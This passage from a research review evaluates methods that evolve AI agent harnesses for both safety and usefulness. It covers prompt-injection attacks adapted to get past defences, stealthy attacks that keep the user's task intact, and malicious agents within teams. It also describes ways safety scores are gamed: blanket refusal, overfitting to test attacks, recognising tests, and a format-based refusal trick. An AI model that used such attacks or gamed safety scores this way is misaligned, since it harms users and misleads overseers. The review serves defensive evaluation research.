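4. The program scores the new scaffold on the search tasks and keeps it if its Tchebycheff distance is smaller than that of a current best.

If a subproblem stalls, its next edit starts from a neighbouring subproblem's scaffold.

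Yu and colleagues also divide each scaffold into a general part and parts for particular benchmarks. Before each edit, the meta-agent decides whether the agent could discover the relevant fact for itself while working and, if so, puts the edit in the general part. For example, the ability to build and run code in a container is useful anywhere, but the right container image depends on the benchmark. A separate operation looks for misplaced pieces and moves them.

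A planner chooses which steps to run for each task. One evolved scaffold produced seven plans for 28 BaxBench tasks. In the most common plan, the scaffold built the program, then tested its web interface and audited its security in parallel, and finally fixed the problems those checks found.

### Eight strategies on the same 30 tasks

Yu and colleagues compared their method with seven other strategies, using the same seed scaffold, tasks and token budget. The table gives the percentage of SecRepoBench search tasks on which the code worked, withstood the exploit, or did both.

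| Strategy | Works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Function only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Safety only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Merge a function prompt and a safety prompt | 66.7 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Evolve two scaffolds separately, then combine | 60.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Hard threshold | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Alternate between function and security | 70.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
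| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| Tchebycheff distance (Harmony Harness) | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

Optimising security alone made three more tasks secure, but joint success didn't change.

The hard threshold raised security by only one task. Exceeding a threshold earns no credit, so security stops improving once the scaffolds pass. A much higher threshold would require more security, but the seed scaffold would fail it, and the search would need another rule to reach a first passing design. This single result is therefore weak evidence against thresholds in general. A search can also combine a threshold with another rule, as *Evolution Under Fire* does by choosing parents from the Pareto front of the designs that meet its utility floor.

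Yu and colleagues attribute their method's higher security to the Tchebycheff rule's focus on the lagging score. The rule protects security only while security is the lagging score, so their further claim that it never accepts a scaffold that improves one score at the expense of the other is too strong. With equal weights and an ideal point of (1, 1), a scaffold scoring 0.60 on function and 0.90 on security has a distance of 0.20. One scoring 0.70 and 0.80 has a distance of 0.15, so it would replace the first even though it is less secure.

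The Tchebycheff rule leads the weighted sum in joint success by 6.7 points, or two tasks. The paper gives no confidence intervals. It describes every rate as the mean of three runs, but every rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 30. Means of three runs would usually include fractions of a task, so either the runs gave nearly identical results or the table shows single runs. The unevolved scaffold's code worked on 66.7% of tasks in this experiment, but on 56.7% of what appear to be the same tasks in a separate one. The paper doesn't explain this three-task difference, which is larger than the Tchebycheff rule's lead.

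These same tasks guided the search, so a rule that optimizes the scores more strongly could do better on them partly by fitting them more closely. The paper reports held-out results for the full Tchebycheff method but not for the weighted sum, the threshold or the alternating search in this comparison.

The gap in security is larger, at 28 tasks against 22, but joint success rose by only two tasks. The other four extra secure results came from code that failed its functional tests. Those results are worth less to a user, since broken code can withstand an exploit just because the vulnerable feature no longer runs properly.

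The rule also contributes less to the final score than the rest of the method. A plain Tchebycheff search reached 63.3% joint success. Dividing the scaffold into general and specific parts raised this to 66.7%, and adding the planner raised it to 76.7%, a total gain of four tasks. With both additions in place, switching from the weighted sum to the Tchebycheff rule gained two tasks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their margin does not come from the rule alone.

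### Function and security often rose together

These tasks aren't a demanding test of how to handle trade-offs. Yu and colleagues examined one five-subproblem search without the general/specific split or the planner. After the first generation, two score pairs were on the Pareto front, 70.0% function with 70.0% security and 56.7% function with 76.7% security. By the third generation, one scaffold had the best value on each score, 70.0% function and 76.7% security, and dominated all the others. Any rule that gives weight to both scores would choose that scaffold, though different rules could still have led the search along different paths.

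On BaxBench, two scaffolds remained on the Pareto front, one with one more working task out of 28 and the other with one more secure task. Yu and colleagues suggest testing the method where the scores conflict more, such as on prompt injection or on security fixes that break older tests.

### Does the extra security carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

Yu and colleagues kept two sets of tasks out of each search, the first similar to the search tasks and the second different. On SecRepoBench, the second set contained types of crash that never appeared during the search.

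They compared Harmony Harness with two existing search methods, Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness and the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent rewrites its own code. They ran Meta-Harness with function, security or both as its objectives, and gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the function and security scores combined into one number. The table shows how many more tasks each method made secure than the unevolved scaffold did, with the paper's percentages converted to whole tasks.

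| Method | SecRepoBench: search tasks | SecRepoBench: unfamiliar | BaxBench: search tasks | BaxBench: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, function only | +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Meta-Harness, security only | +4 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| Meta-Harness, both | +5 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, combined score | +6 | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| Harmony Harness | +11 | +6 | +6 | +3 |

The paper presents these results as the share of the security gain that each search retained. Harmony Harness retained 55% on SecRepoBench and 50% on BaxBench, compared with 20% and 25% for Meta-Harness with both objectives and 0% and 34% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The percentages for the two older searches depend on a single task, so their relative order means little. Harmony Harness's lead on unfamiliar SecRepoBench tasks is much larger, at six tasks against at most one.

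The Darwin Gödel Machine lost its gain at least partly because some of its scaffolds had memorised the search tasks. One treated every fault as the same kind of out-of-bounds read and repaired every program accordingly. Harmony Harness has an operation for finding and removing such assumptions, so its better retention of gains may be due more to that operation than to the Tchebycheff rule.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Yu and colleagues varied which parts of the scaffold could evolve while keeping the objective and budget fixed. A scaffold that the meta-agent rewrote as a single block reached 35.0% joint success on the 60 held-out SecRepoBench tasks. Dividing it into parts raised this to 58.3%, and adding the planner raised it to 76.7%. Some of the first increase may have another cause, because a different table in the paper describes the 35.0% scaffold as evolved without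 feedback from running the code. Still, the scaffold's structure appears to matter far more here than the choice of rule, where the difference was two tasks.

The general part also works on a benchmark it wasn't evolved on. Yu and colleagues loaded only that part when they moved a scaffold from BaxBench to SecRepoBench. Its joint success was 70.0%, compared with 46.7% for the unevolved scaffold and 36.7% for a Meta-Harness scaffold moved the same way. The 70.0% matched the weighted-sum search, which had evolved on the SecRepoBench tasks. From SecRepoBench to BaxBench, the figures were 57.1%, 42.9% and 39.3%, in the same order.

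The largest transfer test used CWEval, a benchmark of 357 short programming tasks in five languages. The agent writes one function from a description, and separate tests check whether the function works and whether it is secure. The scaffold evolved on BaxBench scored 89.4% on security, against 73.9% for the baseline, and 87.4% on joint success, against 73.1%. Joint success was higher in all five languages, including C and C++, which BaxBench doesn't cover. Functionality was 2.0 points lower overall.

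The CWEval baseline was a single attempt by the model inside Claude Code, a commercial coding scaffold, rather than the seed that the search started from. The evolved scaffold beat this baseline, but the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from evolution. Some could come from spending more effort on each task. On BaxBench, the evolved scaffold used about 63,000 tokens per task, twice as many as the unevolved one.

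### A Pareto archive for each request

MOAE, the per-request search by Jiang and colleagues, keeps a Pareto archive of its seven attempts and applies a preference among task success, step quality and safety only at the end. A weighted sum applies that preference from the start of the search.

The main test used 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips within a budget and other constraints. The task score is the weighted share of constraints that the plan meets. The risk score, from 0 to 1, measures how much untrusted text in tool results influences the agent's actions or final answer. Each cell in the table below shows the task score, then the risk score.

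| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt (base agent) | 0.493 / 0.533 | 0.748 / 0.304 | 0.631 / 0.275 |
| Best of seven attempts | 0.557 / 0.369 | 0.816 / 0.280 | 0.705 / 0.244 |
| Weighted sum | 0.546 / 0.391 | 0.792 / 0.207 | 0.643 / 0.280 |
| Tchebycheff distance | 0.557 / 0.347 | 0.817 / 0.193 | 0.642 / 0.271 |
| MOAE, balanced choice | 0.585 / 0.400 | 0.844 / 0.208 | 0.726 / 0.179 |
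| MOAE, lowest-risk choice | 0.497 / 0.129 | 0.650 / 0.063 | 0.538 / 0.022 |

The Tchebycheff row is adapted from *MOCHA* (2026), a method for improving the written skills that agents follow. MOCHA optimises for correctness and for keeping those skills within length limits, but has no safety score. Jiang and colleagues applied its way of choosing parents to their three objectives.

No method had both the highest task score and the lowest risk on all three models. The balanced version of MOAE had a higher task score than the weighted sum on every model. Its risk was much lower on DeepSeek but almost the same on Qwen3 and Gemma. The Tchebycheff adaptation had slightly lower risk than the weighted sum on every model and lower risk than balanced MOAE on two of them.

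The weighted-sum search was a weak baseline. On Qwen3 and DeepSeek, it did worse on both scores than running the original agent seven times and choosing the best attempt. Apart from its scoring rule, it also differed from MOAE in keeping a new attempt only if that attempt's total beat its parent's. Removing only the archive from MOAE tests Pareto preservation more directly. On Gemma, the version without an archive still achieved 91% of the full method's gain in task score and 82% of its reduction in risk. Removing the edits aimed at particular objectives had a larger effect, leaving 46% of the gain and 57% of the reduction.

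The weighted sum's results also depended on its weights, which were equal across the three objectives in the main comparison. When Jiang and colleagues gave safety half the weight on Gemma, the weighted sum reached a risk of 0.142 with a task score of 0.742. This was considerably safer than balanced MOAE, with a task score close to the base agent's. Someone who knows in advance how much weight to give safety could therefore do well with a weighted sum. MOAE's practical advantage is that one search produces several trade-offs, while a weighted sum needs a new search for each set of weights.

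### The price of the safest choice

Choosing the lowest-risk attempt on Gemma cut the risk from 0.304 to 0.063, but the task score fell from 0.748 to 0.650. On DeepSeek, the risk fell almost to zero and the task score dropped by a similar amount. On Qwen3, the risk fell by three quarters and the task score was no lower than the base agent's. However, the balanced choice on Qwen3 had a higher task score, 0.585, than the lowest-risk choice.

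The risk score covers only the attempt that MOAE returns. In a test environment, the program can discard the other six. With a real email account, an attempt that obeyed an attacker would already have sent the message, and choosing a safer attempt afterwards would not undo it. Jiang and colleagues warn against using the method where actions are irreversible. On Gemma, the method also took about ten minutes and 397,000 tokens per request, compared with 57,000 tokens for a single attempt.

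### How reliable is MOAE's lead?

Jiang and colleagues used the normalised gain in hypervolume to measure how much each search expanded the range of available trade-offs. The gain was 0.52 for MOAE and 0.41 for the weighted sum. MOAE produced at least one new attempt that beat the first on all three objectives for 25 requests (13.9%), compared with 17 (9.4%) for the weighted sum. They note that several of the intervals overlap and claim only a potential advantage for MOAE.

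Two results in the paper suggest how much the averages can vary. The rule for choosing the final attempt rejects any with a lower task score or higher risk than the first, so no search should do worse on average than the base agent. Yet the weighted sum's risk on DeepSeek was slightly above the base agent's, and the safety-heavy version's task score on Gemma was slightly below it. This is probably because each search made its own first attempt, and those attempts differed by chance.

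On 200 new test requests, MOAE scored 0.861 on the task and 0.181 on risk, compared with 0.840 and 0.216 for the weighted sum. Best of seven scored 0.852 and 0.194, so simple repetition achieved most of MOAE's improvement over the base agent (0.781 and 0.281). When Jiang and colleagues repeated three of the methods with three random seeds, the intervals for the differences in task score and safety between MOAE and the Tchebycheff adaptation generally included zero. They report a clear advantage of 0.034 in step quality, but the averages in their table, 0.991 and 0.988, differ by only 0.003.

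MOAE also did well on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attacks in the content an agent reads. With Qwen3, 6 of 64 attacks succeeded against the base agent, 5 against best of seven and none against MOAE, which also completed more tasks. With Gemma, direct attacks succeeded three times against the base agent, once against best of seven and never against MOAE. In another Gemma test, no attack succeeded against any method, so that test doesn't show which is safer. Even with no successes in 64 cases, the true rate could still be around 5%. These tests did not include the weighted sum, so they can't be used to rank it.

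### A weighted sum that performed well

*MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) obtained good results with an ordinary weighted sum. Its search ranks scaffolds by accuracy plus safety, weighted equally, minus a small penalty for tokens. Saving 1,000 tokens raises the total as much as gaining one percentage point of accuracy. The meta-agent receives the separate scores and the logs, so it can identify which quality a change improved even though the ranking uses only the total.

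The safety test uses requests that would be dangerous for a particular user. Half of the score comes from refusing those requests and half from helping with matched harmless ones, so an agent that refuses everything scores 0.5. The joint search reached 0.781, compared with 0.569 for a version of Meta-Harness that optimised accuracy alone. Part of the gain came from written safety guidance for the meta-agent, since the score was 0.716 without it.

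The joint search also did better, averaging 0.611 over ten domains, than a search that first improved accuracy subject to a safety requirement and then reduced token use, which averaged 0.584. That comparison mainly tests when to count tokens, so it doesn't show that a weighted sum handles safety better than a Tchebycheff distance or a Pareto archive. The results do show that a weighted sum can work well when the safety score penalises needless refusals.

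### Which differences are larger than chance?

The table gives approximate 95% margins for the main comparisons, calculated from the published rates and the number of tasks. "Improved on everything" means at least one new attempt beat the first on all three of MOAE's objectives.

| Comparison | Measure | Tasks | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tchebycheff and weighted sum, SecRepoBench search tasks | Joint success | 30 | 6.7 ± 22 |
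| Tchebycheff and weighted sum, SecRepoBench search tasks | Security | 30 | 20.0 ± 18 |
| MOAE and weighted sum, TravelPlanner | Improved on everything | 180 | 4.4 ± 7 |
| Harmony Harness and Meta-Harness with both objectives, held-out SecRepoBench | Joint success | 60 | 26.7 ± 17 |
| Harmony Harness and Meta-Harness with both objectives, held-out BaxBench | Joint success | 56 | 9.8 ± 18 |
| Harmony Harness and one attempt in Claude Code, CWEval | Joint success | 357 | 14.3 ± 6 |

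The margins are calculated as if each method's results were a separate sample. The methods ran on the same tasks, so the true margins could be somewhat narrower. But the calculation also leaves out differences between repeated searches, and including them would widen the margins.

Harmony Harness's advantages on held-out SecRepoBench tasks and on CWEval are too large to be sampling error, but they come from the whole system. Results from comparisons that isolate the rule for combining safety and task success are much less certain. The security difference is borderline and comes from tasks the search had already used. If the true joint success rates were 70.0% and 76.7%, researchers would need about 680 tasks per rule for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to repeat each search several times, because one lucky edit can determine the result.

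## Does testing candidates against an adapting attacker give safer designs?

Letting the attacks change during a search has usually produced safer designs, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. *HASTE* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. When its search wrote new attacks every round, the attack success rate fell from 54.0% to 26.0%. When the search kept the first round's attacks throughout, the rate only fell to 53.7%. *Evolution Under Fire* reports a larger drop, from 50.4% to 3.0%, but it measured this on tasks and attacks that its search had already used.

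### Why a fixed set of attacks is a weak target

Many benchmarks reuse a few hand-written attack texts across all their tasks. A scaffold that blocks these by recognising their wording will score as well as one that checks whether each action serves the user. Held-out tasks may not distinguish the two, because their attacks often have the same wording.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against prompt injections rewritten to get past them. Its program keeps a ranked list of attack texts. In each round, a language model reads the list, guesses what kind of defence it faces and writes one new text. The program then counts how many user tasks the new text hijacks, and this count is the attacker's only feedback. On GPT-4o-mini, a classifier called PIGuard stopped all the benchmark's fixed attacks, but 28.0% of the adapted ones succeeded. Four other defences had also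 kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, but only one of them, Progent, resisted the adapted attacks. Progent restricts which tools the agent may call, so it doesn't rely on recognising attacks.

Even rewriting attacks by hand can be enough to get past a defence. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) reworded 48 attacks to look like part of the user's task, and the attacks' success rate against one defence rose from 8.3% to 54.2%.

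A search makes the problem worse because it rewards any rule that fits the test. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searched with fixed attacks but had a separate model review each candidate's code before testing. The reviewer had no access to the test tasks, and it sent back rules that depended on incidental details such as a file name. Without the reviewer, the winning harnesses scored at least as well on the search tasks but 19.5 points lower on held-out tasks. The score was the percentage of tasks completed minus the attack success rate. Another remedy, besides code review, is to change the attacks along with the designs.

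### MaMa: an adversary inside the team

MaMa, which Nöther and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, searches for teams of agents that stay safe when one member turns malicious. The adversary can replace that member's instructions, but it can't change the tools or who may talk to whom. A run has 25 generations, each with the same steps:

1. The program picks an earlier design from the archive, usually one with a high score.
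2. The meta-agent, GPT-5.1, reads the design, feedback on its work and the five strongest attacks against it, then makes one change, such as adding an agent.
3. The program runs the new team without an attack, and an LLM judge grades the quality of its work from 1 to 5.
4. The adversary, Qwen3 32B, makes 25 attempts. In each, it reads its best attacks so far, chooses an agent and writes new instructions for it. A second judge grades safety from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest.
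5. The program adds the design, its scores and the five strongest attacks to the archive.

The search returns the design with the highest sum of quality and safety under attack, the worst-case objective described earlier. In step 1, the program makes 30% of its picks at random. For the rest, it weights each design by exp(3(r − r_max)), where r is the design's total score and r_max is the best total so far. A design one point behind the leader gets about 5% of the leader's weight.

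The quality judge agreed with human labels almost as closely as the safety judge did, with a weighted kappa of 0.80 against 0.88.

Nöther and colleagues also tested the finished designs on two kinds of attack that the search had not used. In a targeted attack, the adversary must make a particular agent perform a particular action, and a fixed rule checks whether the agent did so. In a tool injection, the malicious instruction arrives in a tool's output. The table compares the finished designs with starting teams that already had two standard defences, which limit the tools each agent can use.

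| Environment | Safety under the strongest attacks (1–5) | Targeted attacks that succeeded | Tool injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 1.66 → 3.81 | 56% → 17% | 21.1% → 0.7% |
| Personal assistant | 1.53 → 3.75 | 39% → 15% | 46.3% → 24.5% |
| Financial articles | 2.46 → 4.26 | 9% → 5% | 0% → 0% |
| Code generation | 3.20 → 4.63 | 47% → 25% | 10.3% → 9.7% |

The results on targeted attacks are the best evidence that the designs became safer, because a design couldn't pass that test by scoring well with the judge that guided the search. The gain also exceeds what a simple monitor provides. With separate guardian agents that stop a run when they detect a malicious action, 52% of targeted attacks still succeeded in travel planning and 45% in code generation.

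Many of the best designs require one agent to request any important action, a second to draft it and a third to approve it. An approver can stop a bad booking whether the cause is a malicious agent or a poisoned web page, which may explain why travel planning improved on tool injections too. In code generation, the change on tool injections is smaller than the variation between runs. Telling agents to treat marked text as data, a much simpler defence, did slightly better on these injections, at 7.9%.

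### Preparing for more adversaries

Nöther and colleagues repeated the search with two and three compromised agents. Each cell gives the quality score, then the safety score.

| Environment | One adversary | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.1 / 3.8 | 3.4 / 3.9 | 3.6 / 4.0 |
| Personal assistant | 3.4 / 4.0 | 3.2 / 4.6 | 1.5 / 4.2 |
| Financial articles | 3.8 / 4.3 | 3.7 / 4.5 | 3.5 / 4.0 |
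| Code generation | 3.6 / 4.6 | 3.0 / 4.0 | 2.8 / 4.0 |

They conclude that assuming more adversaries gives safer systems of lower quality. Quality clearly fell, especially for the personal assistant, which dropped from 3.4 to 1.5 on a scale that starts at 1. The safety gain is much less clear, because safety was lower with three adversaries than with one for both financial articles and code generation. The designs may still have become safer if each was tested against the number of adversaries it was built for, since three are harder to resist than one.

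Designing for one adversary may be enough in many cases, because most of the designs built that way stayed safe with up to three compromised agents. With more than three, safety dropped steeply, and the adversary often controlled more than half the team.

### The score depends on the attacker

Before the main experiments, Nöther and colleagues tried six models as the adversary in travel planning. The average safety score under the five strongest attacks ranged from 2.2 with Gemma3 27B to 4.84 with Mistral 7B. With GPT-5-mini it was 3.9, about what MaMa's finished travel planner later scored against Qwen3. A search that uses a weak attacker, or one that tends to refuse, could therefore rate designs as safe from the first generation without making them any safer.

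The finished designs held up against Gemma3, a different strong attacker, scoring between 3.86 and 4.26 in the four environments.

Running a thorough attacker takes a lot of computing time. A MaMa run took between two and almost five days per environment on a server with two high-end GPUs. The OpenAI models used in the experiments also cost $72.

### Attacks that leave the user's task intact

*Evolution Under Fire* alternates between evolving harnesses and evolving prompt injections. GPT-5 writes both, and GPT-4o-mini runs inside the harness. The main benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 shopping, software-project and everyday tasks. Combining these with different attacker goals gives 560 attacked episodes. Programs, rather than an LLM judge, check whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded.

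The first stage evolves harnesses against AgentDyn's own attacks. To become a parent, a harness must keep at least 80% of the initial harness's successes on each of three measures: ordinary tasks, tasks under attack, and 28 direct requests in which the user legitimately asks for something an attacker might want, such as a payment. A harness that blocks malicious payments by losing the ability to make any payment would fail the direct requests that involve paying someone. The initial harness succeeded on 27 of 60 ordinary tasks, 202 of 560 attacked tasks and all 28 direct requests, so a parent needs at least 22, 162 and 23 successes respectively.

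The program allows for luck when it chooses among the qualified harnesses. If a harness had s successes in n trials, the program draws a plausible true rate from the distribution

Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1)

The method draws a rate for every measure, finds the Pareto front of the drawn rates and picks a parent from it at random. The draws typically vary by about six percentage points for a result of 25 out of 28, but by less than one for 17 out of 560. A harness with good results from only a few trials will therefore be on the front in some rounds and off it in others. After 128 new harnesses, the lowest attack success rate was 9.3% with this method, 19.1% with random choice among qualified parents, and 28.0% when each harness had to build on the one before.

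The second stage evolves the attacks. GPT-5 starts from an episode that a good harness handled correctly, reads the log and rewrites only the injected text. The new attack counts only if it achieves the attacker's goal and the agent still completes the user's task. Such attacks are a realistic worry because a user who gets the expected result has little reason to look for a problem. Of 101 distinct successful attacks, 82 met this condition, and 43 of those also worked against all four other harnesses tested.

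In the third stage, the harness search resumed with the 82 attacks added to its tests. The harness it selected allowed 17 successful attacks in 560 episodes, compared with 282 for the initial harness. The selected harness completed 28 ordinary tasks and 219 attacked tasks, slightly more than before, but only 25 of the 28 direct requests.

### How much did the adapted attacks contribute?

As a control, the researchers continued the harness search from the same saved state without the new attacks. Each search produced 128 more harnesses. Among candidates at least as useful as the selected harness on all three measures, the fewest successful attacks allowed by any harness was 17 in the search with the new attacks and 146 in the control search.

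This contrast probably overstates the benefit, because the usefulness cut-offs are the scores of the selected harness, which came from the search with new attacks. The control also found one qualified harness with no more than 32 successful attacks, but that harness missed at least one of the cut-offs. The search with new attacks found four harnesses that safe. This difference still favours adaptation, but it is weak evidence because it comes from a single pair of searches.

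Another control used the same number of new attacks, generated by fixed rules. That search also reached 3.0%, though its best harness completed fewer tasks on all three measures. Much of the security gain may therefore come from more varied attacks, whether or not they adapt to the harness. The adapted attacks seem to have helped more with finding a harness that was both secure and useful.

### The 3.0% is not a held-out result

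Every fully evaluated harness ran on the same 560 attacked episodes. The search used those results to help choose which harnesses became parents, and the final comparison uses them again. Picking the best of more than 200 harnesses on the same episodes favours one that happens to suit them. Yu and colleagues' coding experiments did use held-out tasks, and on those tasks searches lost roughly half or more of their security gain.

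The researchers also tested the harness on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B without evolving it further. Successful attacks fell from 180 to 5 out of 560 episodes, so the harness doesn't depend on GPT-4o-mini. But the tasks and attacks were the same, so this doesn't test the harness on new ones.

With Qwen3.5, 15 of the 82 adapted attacks (18%) succeeded against the evolved harness, compared with 0.9% of the benchmark's own attacks. The search had also used the adapted attacks, and a new attacker could succeed more often.

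The improvement was also much smaller on Agent-SafetyBench, which covers a wider range of unsafe behaviour and uses a model to judge safety. With Qwen2.5-7B in the harness, the attack success rate fell from 82.6% to 62.0%, and helpfulness fell from 54.8% to 48.3%.

### Hand-made defences that stop attacks and work

*Evolution Under Fire* also tested published defences on AgentDyn. The table shows most of the results with GPT-4o-mini.

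| Defence | How it works | Ordinary tasks completed (of 60) | Attacked tasks completed (of 560) | Successful attacks (of 560) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial harness) | – | 27 | 202 | 282 |
| Repeat User Prompt | Repeats the user's request after each tool result | 25 | 211 | 177 |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools before work starts | 3 | 34 | 26 |
| ROPE | Accepts sensitive details only from trusted sources | 18 | 166 | 24 |
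| DRIFT | Checks actions against limits derived from the request | 9 | 89 | 11 |
| ActGuard | Audits each action before it runs | 24 | 138 | 10 |
| AgentWatcher | Checks the text that most influenced each action | 23 | 53 | 0 |
| MELON | Blocks actions that the agent would take even without the user's request | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| CaMeL | Separates the plan from untrusted data and limits where data can go | 0 | 0 | 0 |
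| Evolved harness | Found by the search | 28 | 219 | 17 |

Three defences stopped every attack, but CaMeL completed no tasks and MELON completed only three of the 60 ordinary ones. AgentWatcher still did most of the ordinary work, but it completed only 53 of 560 tasks under attack. An attacker could therefore stop the agent from working by planting almost any instruction. All three defences would rank above the evolved harness on attack success alone, but none would meet the 80% floor.

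AgentDyn is especially hard for strict defences because many of its tasks require the agent to follow instructions it finds in outside content. Li and colleagues also found that CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. On AgentDojo, an older benchmark with simpler tasks, it completed 41.0% and no attacks succeeded. The tasks that need outside instructions are also the riskiest. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the content the agent reads determine what it does.

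The comparison favours the evolved harness, because the search selected it on these same episodes. Some of the defences are also imperfect reproductions. For example, AgentWatcher's public code lacked a central component, which the researchers had to supply. With Qwen3.5, ROPE let 3 of the 82 adapted attacks succeed, while the evolved harness let 15 succeed. However, ROPE completed 62 of the user tasks and the evolved harness completed 80. This test favours ROPE, because GPT-5 had written the attacks to defeat evolved harnesses.

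### New attacks against frozen ones

HASTE is designed for a new kind of attack that defenders know only from a research paper or a few examples. In each round, one model writes safety requirements for the harness, and another writes new attacks and some harmless tasks. A third model, which doesn't see the attacks, edits the harness to meet the requirements. The results then go back to the first two models. A run has five rounds with 16 test cases each.

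Xiong and colleagues used 300 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench to measure the effect of renewing the attacks, with Qwen3-8B in the harness. They ran each version three times and used a different judge for the final test.

| Version | Attack success rate | Safe and successful completions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.0% | 45% |
| First round's attacks reused | 53.7% | 48% |
| New attacks every round | 26.0% | 54% |

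The difference between reused and new attacks is far larger than the variation between runs. But the reused attacks were a poor fixed set. A model wrote them from a description of the threat, before any harness had failed, so they may have been too easy to be of much use in the search.

Fixed examples worked much better when they were real cases from the benchmark. When Xiong and colleagues gave Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness a small fixed set of these cases, its attack success rate averaged 32.0% over four models, compared with 51.4% for no defence. HASTE reached 28.5% when it combined the same cases with new attacks, and 35.8% with new attacks alone. On this evidence, an adapting attacker is most useful when good examples are scarce. HASTE with real cases also had a higher rate of safe and successful completions than Meta-Harness, 58.4% against 49.9%.

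As Xiong and colleagues increased the number of rounds or test cases, the version of HASTE that used only generated attacks first improved and then got worse. They suggest that the generated attacks drifted away from the real threat. The version that kept some real cases in every round was more stable.

Adapting to new attacks can also weaken protection against old ones. When Xiong and colleagues introduced eight types of risk one after another, attacks of the first type generally became more successful as the harness adapted to later types. A search that adds new attacks should therefore keep testing candidates against the old ones.

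### Searches with fixed attacks

Some searches have improved safety without an adapting attacker. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) evolved a harness with four separate parts: a system prompt, a set of safety rules, a memory of past failures and a policy for using tools. The search used 15 Agent-SafetyBench tasks, each tested without an attack and under five fixed types of attack. In each of 20 rounds, GPT-5.5 diagnosed the failures, decided which part was responsible and proposed a limited edit. The edited harness replaced the current one only if it was safer and at least as useful, which happened five times.

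| Measure | No defence | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 34.6% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Unsafe behaviour without an attack | 42.9% | 25.7% | 19.8% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 38.7% | 33.5% | 47.6% |
| Harm score on AgentHarm | 51.9% | 19.8% | 9.8% |

Attack success fell by 29.1 points, and 26.0 of those came from the hand-written starting harness. Evolution contributed the other 3.1 points and made the agent considerably more useful under attack.

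The paper labels the Agent-SafetyBench results "held-in", but according to its appendix, the final test used 185 tasks kept out of the search. The starting harness's rates for three of the attack types support the appendix. They are 7.6%, 10.3% and 4.3%, which match 14, 19 and 8 out of 185 and can't come from the full set of 200. A greater concern is that GPT-5.5 both proposed the edits and judged the results. On AgentHarm, the harm score fell by half during evolution. That result is more independent, because the search never used that benchmark and GPT-4o was the judge.

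Qu and colleagues used the same five types of attack in the search and the final test, so the 5.5% is weak evidence of how the design would fare against an attacker who adapts. Li and colleagues tested one of their harnesses, which they had also evolved on fixed attacks, against an attacker that rewrote each injection after reading the agent's log and the judge's verdict. The attack success rate rose from 10.7% to 17.9% after 16 attempts per task. If every attempt had an independent 10.7% chance, the attacker would have succeeded on about 84% of the tasks, so the harness's weaknesses must be concentrated in a small group of tasks.

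Li and colleagues also took harnesses evolved on AgentDojo and tested them unchanged on AgentDyn. Across three models, the agents completed 75.0% of tasks on average, and none of the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded. A search with fixed attacks can therefore produce defences that work on unfamiliar tasks, at least when a reviewer removes rules that fit only the test.

### What an adapting attacker leaves untested

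Testing against an adapting attacker covers only the kinds of attack that the attacker can make. MaMa's adversary rewrites the instructions of team members, and the attacks in *Evolution Under Fire* change only the text that an agent reads. The user is honest in both, so a harness could resist every such attack and still help a malicious user write malware.

The attacker may also miss attacks it is capable of finding. *AgenticRed* (2026), a search for programs that attack language models, found that the models writing these programs kept returning to similar designs, probably because they had learned them from published research. When one model writes both the attacks and the defences, as GPT-5 did for AgentDyn, the attacks may miss the same weaknesses that the defences leave open.

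The AgentDyn experiment ran only one round of attack evolution and did not test the final harness against a new round. Another round might find dozens more attacks or almost none. Repeating the attack search with the same budget after each new harness, and counting the new attacks found, would show whether the defence is improving against the attacker.

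## How can a safety score rise without the agent becoming safer?

An agent can get a higher safety score by refusing more requests, exploiting the LLM judge's mistakes, blocking only the attacks in the benchmark, behaving well only when it recognises a test, or doing harm in a step that nobody scores. In agent design searches, researchers have found excessive refusals, overfitting to test cases and a disabled check. The evidence that agents exploit judge errors and recognise tests comes from other settings.

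### Refusing too much

Adding a task benchmark to the objective doesn't always prevent blanket refusal. AgentBreeder's objective included one, and the search still produced a scaffold that refused questions outside its own subject. A scaffold could also sort requests by format. If the task benchmark is multiple choice and the harmful requests are open-ended, a few lines of code can pass requests that list answer options to the model and refuse the rest.

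Adding this rule to candidate A from the earlier example gives a new candidate, E. It answers the task questions exactly as A does and refuses nearly all the harmful requests.

| Candidate | Task score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.99 |

E dominates the other three, so the Pareto front shrinks to E alone, and every rule that maximises both scores selects it. Its equally weighted sum is 0.895, compared with 0.725 for C. Its Tchebycheff distance is zero because E is the ideal point. It passes any safety threshold up to 0.99 and any utility floor up to 0.80. The hypervolume rises from 0.621 to 0.792, which would look like a major improvement in the search log. Yet E is no better than A at recognising harm. It would refuse to write a birthday message, and an operator who removed the rule to make the agent useful would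 be left with A.

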